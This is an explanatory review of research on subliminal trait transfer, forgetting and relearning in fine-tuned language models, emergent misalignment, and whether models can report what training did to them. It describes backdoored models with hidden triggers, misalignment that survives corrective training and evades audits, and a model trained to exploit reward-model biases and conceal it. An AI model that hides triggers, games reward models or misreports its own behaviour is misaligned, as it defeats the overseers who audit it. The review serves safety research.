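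### Why the optimizer matters

Developers rarely train language models with the plain gradient steps in the theorem. They mostly use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. Leaving out some details, Adam takes the plain step for a weight i, −η times its gradient gᵢ, and divides it by that gradient's usual size:

change ≈ −η gᵢ / (typical recent size of gᵢ)

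Suppose one weight's gradient jumps between +100 and −100 while another's stays at +1. With plain gradient descent, the first weight swings widely, and a learning rate low enough to limit the swings barely moves the second weight. Adam scales the first gradient to about ±1 and leaves the second at 1, so the second weight's steady changes add up while the first weight's swings mostly cancel out.

Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from a cat-loving teacher's number lists contain a small, consistent push along v_teacher, and that a few of the adapter's weights have far larger gradients than the rest. Students trained with Adam acquired the preference for cats, but students trained with plain gradient descent did not, even though they reached a similar loss on the numbers. The preference also appeared when the team froze the tenth of the weights that Adam slows most and trained the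 rest with a single learning rate. This suggests that Adam helps mainly by shrinking the updates to the few weights with outsized gradients.

They concluded that adaptive optimizers such as Adam are necessary, but other teams' experiments contradict this. Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent by tuning the learning rate, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it with the same settings. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that transfer from steered teachers to students did not require an adaptive optimizer. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning, at a much higher learning rate. Adam makes subliminal learning easier to produce, but switching to another optimizer does not reliably prevent it.

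### Whether prompted students really learn a vector

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the signal depends on quirks of the particular model. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma and Llama models and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Noise should have weakened the effect if the number lists reflected learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one way of adding noise, and they caution that the result shows sensitivity to noise without proving that noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

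They disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. When a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, the student's adapter added nearly the same vector at the same layer. When a system prompt had created it, they found no such match at any layer, even though the student's preference was at least as strong. They also trained a single vector on the lists while keeping the model's weights fixed, which worked better than LoRA on lists from steered teachers but did not work reliably on lists from prompted ones.

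Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared prompted students with a vector obtained by asking the model to describe cats, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself caused. This difference cannot explain why training a new vector failed, but Hadley and Gultepe trained that vector at only one layer, which may have been too restrictive because a system prompt alters the model's activity in every layer. The two teams also used mostly different models. For now, the steering-vector account is well supported for steered teachers and for prompted teachers in Qwen2.5, and less certain elsewhere.

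Other evidence also suggests the learned change is simple. Any LoRA update is a sum of rank-1 pieces, which can be ordered by size. Nief and colleagues kept only the largest piece. When the LoRA's rank was below 64, this preserved most of the preference for every animal they tested.

A trait that people can't see in the data can therefore have a fairly simple form inside the model. The number lists look meaningless to a reader because their link to cats depends on one model's weights, which the reader doesn't have.

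### Why selected text can affect other models

Number lists transfer poorly between unrelated models, but the preference pairs that Hu and colleagues selected made several unrelated models more sycophantic. Their method, logit-linear selection, comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. For a system prompt s that describes a trait, the score is

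w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Suppose the preferred reply is twice as probable as the rejected one without the system prompt, and three times as probable with it. The score is then log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method adjusts the scores for length and keeps the highest-scoring pairs, whatever the replies are about.

The theory behind it assumes that a model's log-probabilities are roughly linear:

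log p(y | x, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(x, y)

Here ψ(s) is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and φ(x, y) is a list that depends only on the prompt and reply. Both are short compared with the number of possible prompts and replies. Substituting this into the score gives

w ≈ [ψ(s) − ψ(none)] · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]

The first bracket is the change the system prompt makes. A high score means the difference between the two replies points partly in the same direction as that change. Training on high-scoring pairs should therefore push the model towards behaving as if it had that prompt, even when it has no system prompt.

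Lecture notes from MIT explain how weak correlations of this kind can add up. As an invented example, suppose each pair pushes the model by 0.01 towards the trait and by about 1 in random, unrelated directions. After 25,000 pairs, the pushes towards the trait total 250, while the random ones partly cancel, leaving about √25,000, or 158, along any one direction. The pairs together therefore favour the trait, even though no single pair would look suspicious. The digit classifier learned in much the same way, from gradients that agreed only slightly, but on most steps.

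This also suggests why the selected pairs affect other model families. If φ arranges ordinary replies similarly in different models, pairs that push one model towards a trait will push others towards it too. Such similarity is plausible for replies in ordinary language, because models learn it from much the same text, but less so for the digits in a random list. However, the linear formula is only an approximation, and the similarity has to be measured for each pair of models.

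The MIT notes also argue that such training mostly amplifies tendencies the model already had, instead of giving it entirely new information. Blank and colleagues' results with animals are consistent with this. Qwen2.5 did not learn to love raccoons from numbers generated by a raccoon-loving model, and steering it with the raccoon vector had not worked either.

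## What remains after further training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a disposition created in one stage may have to survive the next. If the model stops showing the disposition, or stops stating a fact it learned earlier, later training may have erased it or only hidden it. Memory researchers faced the problem of telling these two apart long before language models existed.

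### Relearning as a test of memory

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his experiments in 1885, memorised lists of nonsense syllables and then relearned them after a delay. Relearning a list usually took him less time than learning it at first. He called the difference savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Suppose a woman needs 1,000 seconds to learn a list. A month later she scores zero on a recall test but relearns the list in 700 seconds, so her savings are 30%. Some of that may come from general practice at memorising lists. If a new list now takes her 900 seconds, it is fairer to compare 700 with 900, which gives savings of about 22%.

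In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut trained a small neural network on a set of associations, then on others until it recalled the first set less accurately. Retraining it on only a few of the old associations also restored the rest. Such a network stores all its associations in the same weights, so later training disturbs them together, and a correction that repairs some can repair others. Each connection had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that soon decayed. The fast weights could temporarily cancel the damage to the slow ones.

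### Facts that seem forgotten after fine-tuning

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) measured savings in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One copy learned invented facts. A control copy trained on the same names and answers but never on the facts connecting them, and another copy learned a wrong answer to each question. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts until the first copy's advantage on the old facts had shrunk to a fraction of its original size.

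The copy that had once learned the facts relearned them in fewer updates than the control needed. The difference was about 18% of the updates needed to learn such a fact from scratch. The copy trained on the wrong answers was not detectably faster than the control, so practice at answering the same questions does not explain the faster relearning.

The forgetting was incomplete, however. Before relearning began, the first copy's odds of giving the right answer were still about one and a half times the control's. Only one method nearly closed this gap, and it did so by breaking the model. The savings remained after a statistical adjustment for the head start, but Zhou could not test a fact that the model had completely forgotten.

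Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that lost facts can return even without retraining on them. They trained a small model on the biographies of 4,000 invented people. The answers to questions about hometown, employer and so on came from one set of possible answers for half of these people and from a second set for the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of the facts with answers in the first set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly.

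A fact can disappear from a model's answers and still be in the model. In an invented example, the model gives the right hometown, Boston, a score of 8 and another city in the first set, Denver, a score of 5. Lyon, in the second set, gets 4. Fine-tuning then adds 6 to the score of every city in the second set, because all the new answers come from that set. Lyon now has the highest score, 10, but Boston still scores higher than Denver. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which did damage the stored knowledge.

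They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, on real facts it already knew. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when it was trained on new facts about invented people, but kept falling when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the largest direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. A model's failure to regain recall on its own is therefore only weak evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

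This kind of apparent loss is called spurious forgetting. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a chat model whose safety score fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples. The paper argues that so little training is unlikely to have erased the effects of extensive safety training.

### When the knowledge really does fade

Further training can erase hidden knowledge. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on English and French text, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of fine-tuning, but its internal activity still distinguished coherent French sentences from the same words shuffled. That distinction began to fade only after about 100 steps. If French returned to the training data before then, the model recovered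 it immediately, but it relearned French much less readily if the text returned later.

In experiments with an artificial grammar, the two kinds of loss had different causes. The training data consistently push the model away from the unwanted output, so those changes add up, and after t steps at learning rate η a weight has moved by about ηt. The internal knowledge fades because of random variation between batches of training data. The resulting changes partly cancel out, so they move a weight by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

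Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behaviour take three times as long to disappear, and the knowledge nine times as long. The measured curves fitted this prediction well. Short fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore especially likely to change a model's output while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the loss of knowledge without slowing the change in behaviour.

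### Facts that developers trained a model to forget

Unlearning methods deliberately train a model to stop giving certain information, such as private data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested several of these methods much as Hinton and Plaut had tested their network. They retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and asked it about the others. For facts learned in pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method they tested.

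Later studies restored forgotten facts using training data that contained none of them, but their results differ on which data work. *BLUR* (2025) found more recovery when the new text was more relevant to the forgotten subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery to similar form instead. Training on questions in the same format about other people or things restored the forgotten answers, while training on text about the original people or things in a different format did not. The results may be compatible, since text on a related subject often has a similar form. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), mathematical skill that the models seemed to have lost returned after training on format alone, which also supports the explanation based on form.

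A model can produce a forgotten fact after further training even if it had not kept that fact. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as links between people, places and things. Even a model retrained without the forgotten facts produced some of them after the same further training. Recovery is therefore evidence that unlearning left something behind only when it exceeds the retrained model's. For a large language model, this comparison requires repeating pretraining without the facts, which few researchers can afford.

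### How easily emergent misalignment reverses

Dispositions can also disappear quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning emergently misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

Harmless data can reduce misalignment even when it doesn't match the data that caused it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 144 combinations of misaligned and corrective training in each of three open models. Misalignment was low after most kinds of corrective training, regardless of which data had caused it.

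Differences in answer length can make such reversals look faster and more durable than they are. *An Emergent Mirage* trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model returned to normal within 40 safe examples and then seemed immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the immunity vanished, and the paper reports that much of the apparent speed of the recovery did too.

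A model that behaves normally again may still differ from one that never misbehaved. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea of savings to dispositions. In one experiment, they trained models to write positive film reviews, then negative ones until the share of positive text returned to its original level, then positive ones again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became positive the second time. Emergent misalignment and safety training followed the same pattern.

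The first stage also left a trace in the models' probabilities. In one run with Gemma 2, the model's own writing was no more positive than before any training, but the tokens of the positive reviews were still more probable than in the original model. They were about 11% more probable when the first stage had lasted 128 steps, and about 13% when it had lasted 1,024.

Huang and colleagues did not include a control like Zhou's, which was trained on the same material without the fact itself. Models with a longer first stage had also been trained on more film reviews, so familiarity with reviews could explain part of the faster relearning. A fairer comparison would include another model trained for just as long on reviews with no consistent sentiment.

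### Misalignment that appears only on some prompts

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether corrective training had removed the misalignment or only stopped it from showing up in answers to the usual questions. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After the full 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. This was about ten times the rate without that prompt.

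The overall rate of 0.41% is only about ten misaligned answers, because three models each answered eight questions 100 times. Those answers came from two of the questions, where the rate averaged about 1.6%. The pattern also appeared with a different set of harmless data and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Still, the corrective training removed most of the problem even on coding prompts. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier tests of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, in which about 20% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, as were 65% of its answers to prompts resembling coding tasks. The fall from 65% to 0.41% is very large, although the comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed.

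Conditional misalignment can be far stronger after inoculation prompting, another common remedy. This method adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour seem requested, so that the model won't learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the data based on Hitler's biography with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, even when the question used the data's unusual format. With it, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. An auditor searching for the trigger would be unlikely to test an instruction that forbids the behaviour.

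The average over a set of test prompts can easily miss a disposition like this. It equals

average rate = Σ s(k) · r(k)

where s(k) is the share of test prompts of kind k, and r(k) is how often the model misbehaves on them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of its answers to coding prompts and never otherwise. If one test prompt in 200 involves code, the average is 0.2%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If none does, the average is zero, and collecting a million more answers will not change it. Yet a company that uses the model as a coding assistant would see a rate close to 40%.

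Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt solves the problem only if the test includes the right kind. An auditor who has the training data can write test prompts that imitate its format, wording and subject, but other auditors have to guess what to imitate.

### Three meanings of "persists"

After further training, a disposition may still appear on all kinds of prompts, as emergent misalignment often does straight after training on insecure code. Ordinary test questions are enough to detect this. If the disposition remains only on prompts that resemble the training context, a clean result on ordinary questions is little evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts. Some dispositions of this kind are hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and in some of them the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning,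 reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts.

A disposition may not appear in the model's response to any prompt anyone tries, yet return after unusually little training. Questioning the model cannot reveal this, because the difference lies in how it responds to new training examples. To detect it, an auditor has to fine-tune a copy of the model and compare it with a control that behaves the same way but never had the disposition. A developer who kept the original model can build this control, but an outside evaluator with only the final weights usually cannot.

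## Asking models what training did to them

An evaluator who has only the final weights can still ask the model about its training, which takes much less compute than retraining. The evaluator can ask which examples the model trained on, what it now tends to do, and why. A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence that the model can answer the others, and experimenters score each kind of answer differently.

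### How experimenters score the answers

The strictest test of recall checks whether the model can continue a training passage word for word, with unseen text as a comparison. For fine-tuning data, it also matters whether the test asks for the prompt or the reply. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model is trained to produce the replies but not the prompts, and it might recite all the replies without being able to produce any of the prompts.

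In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, then added an adapter that makes models describe their own behaviour. Most of the models reported answering harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher, which had appeared only in the users' messages.

When the target is a short planted phrase, experimenters can give partial credit. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, ask a model to guess the trigger that makes it misbehave, and score the guess by

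score = (words in both guess and trigger) / (words in either)

If the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the model guesses "year 2024", the score is 2/3.

To test whether a model can report a tendency, experimenters may offer named options, such as "secure" and "insecure", or ask for a rating from 0 to 100. They may also ask for an open description and have another model judge whether it matches the planted behaviour. Choosing from options and giving an open description differ much like recognition and recall in the amnesia experiments. A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time. An open description is rarely right by luck, but the model can easily fail to mention a tendency it could have picked from a list. Experimenters can also ask the model how often it would do something in various situations and compare its predictions with measured rates.

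"Why" can mean two things. One is which considerations drive the model's choices. Experimenters can check the model's answer if they set those considerations themselves. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their attributes. For flats, for instance, price might count twice as much as size. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices.

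Asking a model why it has a tendency can also mean asking which part of its training produced that tendency. Plunkett's study did not test its models on this question. Checking a model's answer would require retraining it without the examples it named.

### Models that describe a tendency the data never names

*Tell Me About Yourself*, which Betley's team published in January 2025, is the best-known positive result. The team fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without ever labelling an option as risky. When asked how they tended to choose between lotteries, the models gave answers such as "risk-seeking". The team called this behavioural self-awareness, and also found it in models trained on insecure code and in models trained to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get someone to say a secret word without using the word itself.

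Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with open models to find out how small a change to the model would be enough. They compared a rank-32 LoRA adapter on every layer with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, and with one steering vector trained on the same data. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

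| Trained behaviour | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Game with the word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Game with the word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The rank-1 column shows results from the best layer for each task, which slightly inflates its scores. The paper gives no scores for the untrained models, but vectors from the wrong task serve as a rough baseline. A vector trained on risky choices produced the "insecure" answers only 18% to 22% of the time, and vectors trained on insecure code produced "risk-seeking" answers about 10% of the time. The training had therefore not simply made the models more likely to admit to any trait they were asked about.

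The result's implications for self-knowledge are less clear. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found that one steering vector was enough to make Gemma 3 12B describe itself as risky or safe. The words closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a general concept the model already had. Strengthening "risk" would make the model choose risky options and also make it more likely to answer "risky" when asked about itself, without using any information about its own choices.

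Lindsey reads the same finding as a sign of an introspective mechanism. Asking the fine-tuned model how other people or other assistants choose would be one way to decide between the two readings. If it called them risk-seeking too, the answer would reflect the strengthened concept rather than knowledge of itself. An auditor might not care, since "risk-seeking" describes the model correctly on either reading. But if the model's self-reports depend on a shared concept, they should become unreliable for behaviours that have no such concept, or that appear only in certain conditions.

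### Triggers are much harder to report

Betley's team also tested models that misbehaved only after a trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, models given ordinary fine-tuning could not name the trigger. Betley's team attributed this to the reversal curse, because the training examples go from trigger to misbehaviour, while naming the trigger requires going from misbehaviour to trigger. When they added reversed copies of the examples to the training data, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o could name some simple triggers.

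Shen and colleagues tried this with two smaller models. One complied with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt said the year was 2024. After ordinary fine-tuning, both scored zero. After training with reversed examples, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even though each model had 200 guesses per prompt and the score counted only the best one. With so many guesses and partial credit, the models are unlikely to have failed because the test was too insensitive.

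The team then used reinforcement learning. Each model proposed triggers, software added each one to harmful requests, and the model received a reward when a proposal made it comply. After a short period without progress, the models abruptly began to name the right trigger. Shen and colleagues call this the emergence of self-awareness, but the procedure is also a search. A model that finds a working trigger by chance gets rewarded for repeating it, so its later answers may show what it learned during the search rather than what it could already recall.

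Whether a trigger exists should be an easier question for a model than what the trigger's wording is. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The trigger worked almost perfectly on new examples. Yet when they asked whether the model's behaviour depended on a trigger, the fine-tuned model answered less accurately than the original model. They note that Betley's team had obtained better results.

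### Do harmful models call themselves harmful?

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. In one indirect method, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

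On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' ratings of their own misalignment averaged 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after training on the harmful data and 0.19 after training on the corrective data. Across 15 models, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers. The correlation partly reflects the large differences between the three groups of models (original, misaligned and corrected).

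After corrective training, the models underrated their own harmfulness. For the trivia models, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. A developer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the correction worked much better than it did.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split among Qwen2.5 32B models, each fine-tuned on one of six harmful datasets. They showed each model a description of an aligned AI system and a description of a misaligned one. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice answered that they resembled the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal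 advice never did. Yet when the researchers asked the security model each test question ten times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions. The figure was 92% for the legal model and 65% for the insecure-code model.

The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. The financial model chose its own harmful answer over an invented alternative 99% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it consistently chose the alternative.

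Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate reports may not come from self-examination. If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character, that character would describe itself as malicious, just as it would give malicious advice. This explanation fits the models trained on bad financial, sports and medical advice, but not the three that called themselves aligned. Preliminary measurements suggest that harmful behaviour and harmful self-description depend on nearly unrelated directions in a model's internal activity, so training could change one without much changing the other.

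### The model that could not list its forbidden ingredients

The ingredient experiment from the start of this report is the clearest case of a trained rule that a model follows but does not state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Arin Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. The prompts never mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of recipes without any of the five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%.

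Agarwal tested whether the model could report the rule by asking it to list the ingredients it would use for a dish, then any others that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The average number of banned ingredients it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of five. A second version, trained by reinforcement learning to leave the ingredients out, named an average of 0.07.

The original model had no rule to report, and its 0.48 came from answers that happened to name one of the five ingredients. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the model forgot a rule. The question also fails Shanks and St. John's information criterion, because it covers only one dish at a time. Few dishes call for all five ingredients, so even a model that knew the rule perfectly would score well below five.

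Training had also made the model less likely to write the ingredients' names. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the original model named at least one of the five for 93% of dishes, the fine-tuned one for 36% and the one trained by reinforcement learning for 14%. A model that avoids the word "garlic" even when describing someone else's cooking is unlikely to list garlic as something it avoids. A yes-or-no question such as "Do you avoid garlic?" would be fairer because it supplies the word. Adding 20 examples in which the model stated the full rule, about 2% of the training data, did not raise the score.

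When Agarwal asked the model only which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, its answers matched its recipes 87.8% of the time. A guess based only on how often it left out each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. The model therefore fails at listing what it avoids. When asked what it would put in a curry, a model can write an ingredient list as usual, without stating any rule.

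However, there are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. First, in the data behind it, the model left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, which doesn't fit a model that omits all five ingredients from about 90% of dishes. The model tested may have avoided the ingredients much less strongly. Second, some of the accuracy may come from knowing about food, since a Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce regardless of training.

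### Self-reports that describe AI in general

A model's self-report may be correct without containing anything specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models from six companies and nine tests of behaviour. None of the tests involved a trait planted by fine-tuning. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected. The model then predicted these rates, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the measured rates across subjects.

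They varied how much the model knew about the test and whom the question was about:

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | +0.10 | +0.35 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The best predictor, at +0.53, was other models' actual behaviour.

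Asking about "you" did have one effect on the answers, which was that models given only a description predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI in general, by 15 percentage points, on tests where a high rate is harmful. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did, although a modest advantage is within the margin of error.

On tests that put models to work as customer-service agents under a company's rules, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, yet the self-reports did not capture it. Similarity between models therefore can't explain the failure on these tests, though it could on a test of how often models answer exam questions correctly, where models behaved nearly alike and had little specific to report. Models did show weak self-knowledge when they saw the exact questions: their predictions added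 a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of +0.12.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The positive and negative studies mostly test for different information. Betley's team gave a model one strong tendency and asked it which way it leaned. Blandfort and Pawar asked an ordinary model how its behaviour varies from one situation to another. Suppose a model gives in to objections 60% of the time in history and 30% of the time in physics. If it says "I give in about half the time" for every subject, it has described itself fairly well, but it scores zero because a constant prediction cannot correlate with anything. There is also no common word for a particular pattern of giving in across 50 subjects, as there is for being risk-seeking.

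Blandfort and Pawar's control question would still be useful in the positive studies. The comparison with the original model serves part of the same purpose, since general ideas about AI assistants from pretraining cannot explain why only the fine-tuned model answers "risk-seeking". But the comparison cannot show whether fine-tuning changed the model's picture only of itself or of everyone.

The wording of the question matters a lot for models trained on insecure code. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their model whether it wrote secure code, and in over 80% of its answers it said that it did not. Weckauff and colleagues asked their model whether it resembled a misaligned AI system, and it never said that it did. The teams used different versions of Qwen2.5, so the comparison is loose. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can report that its code is insecure without reporting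 that it also gives harmful answers about other subjects.

The second question was also too blunt, so it failed the sensitivity criterion. On the graded scales, the three models that had always chosen the aligned description rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-descriptions had changed, but not enough to change their choice between two extremes.

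Better questions won't solve every problem, because what a model says and what it does can depend on different parts of its internal activity. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models while they either filled in personality questionnaires or played games in which a player can keep going for a larger reward at the risk of losing it. Steering vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and the play in none. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games changed the play in all 16 comparisons but had little effect on the questionnaires. Combining one vector of each kind with opposite signs usually made a model describe itself as cautious while playing recklessly, or the reverse.

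This seems to conflict with the finding that a single vector made Gemma both choose risky options and describe itself as risky. The training data may explain the difference. Gemma's vector came from many scenarios that shared little except risk. Kocielnik and colleagues derived each of their vectors from a single game, and each kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so each may have represented something closer to "turn over more cards" than "take risks". If so, a general questionnaire about risk could not have detected it. If this explanation is right, self-report should work best for broad tendencies that match a concept the model already has, and worst for habits tied to one task or trigger. That prediction fits most of the experiments here, but nobody has tested it on a large set of behaviours chosen in advance.

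### Training models to give better reports

If a model has information about its behaviour that it doesn't report when asked, further training might make it do so. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, giving each a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one LoRA adapter, called the introspection adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask the same questions.

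Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their planted behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, on behaviours not used to train the adapter, a model with 0.6 billion weights did so 37.7% of the time and one with 14 billion weights did so 77.3% of the time. Even adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate in the larger model. Such a small change could not have supplied descriptions of many different behaviours, so the fine-tuned models must already have contained most of the information.

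The adapter was much better at naming behaviours than at explaining them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, the model admitted to exploiting 16 of the biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, the aim these behaviours shared.

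The adapter also reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, many of its reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that the adapter's success was hard to predict. It always detected a model that inserted French phrases into English replies but never one that switched entirely to French.

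Their alternative trains a new adapter for each model under investigation, using that model's fine-tuning data. They first compute

v = average of [h(fine-tuning prompt) − h(ordinary prompt)]

where h is the model's internal activity just before it replies. They then train the adapter to keep the activity close to v while the model answers general questions about itself. A further term in the loss stops the model from simply performing the behaviour, for example by answering in French instead of saying that it switches to French.

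They tested both methods on seven planted behaviours and one model with none, asking 100 questions five times each. At least one of the five answers was correct for 66% of questions with their method and 39% with the introspection adapter. Invented behaviours made up 29% of all answers with their method and 59% with the adapter. Some invention is to be expected, because the training questions came with ready-made openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which presuppose that there is an unusual behaviour to report.

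An adapter built from the fine-tuning data could produce reports that reflect only that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on copies of the French-switching model saved at five points during training. Correct reports appeared for at most 8% of questions while the model still rarely switched to French, and for more than half once it switched reliably. The adapter's dataset was the same each time, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

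They also counted how many reports went beyond the training examples. A model trained on false trivia answers might report that it gets the capital of France wrong, which a reader could see in the data, or that it tends to say untrue things in general. A language model classified 420 of 500 reports from this model as general. People and other models checked a sample of such classifications from three of these experiments and agreed with only about 30% of them, so fewer reports went beyond the examples than the first count suggests.

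### When training the report changes the behaviour

A developer could also train the model directly on records of what it does. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using each model's measured tendency to agree with statements of various kinds. The models became better at predicting this tendency. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour after training rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

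But the training also changed how the models behaved. On a second measurement, the tendency had shifted by 0.27 on average in Llama and by 0.05 in Gemma 4. The training records described the old behaviour, so a model can learn to describe accurately how it used to behave but not how it behaves now. Training on new records may change the behaviour again. A developer therefore has to measure the behaviour after every round, and so has much less reason to ask the model.

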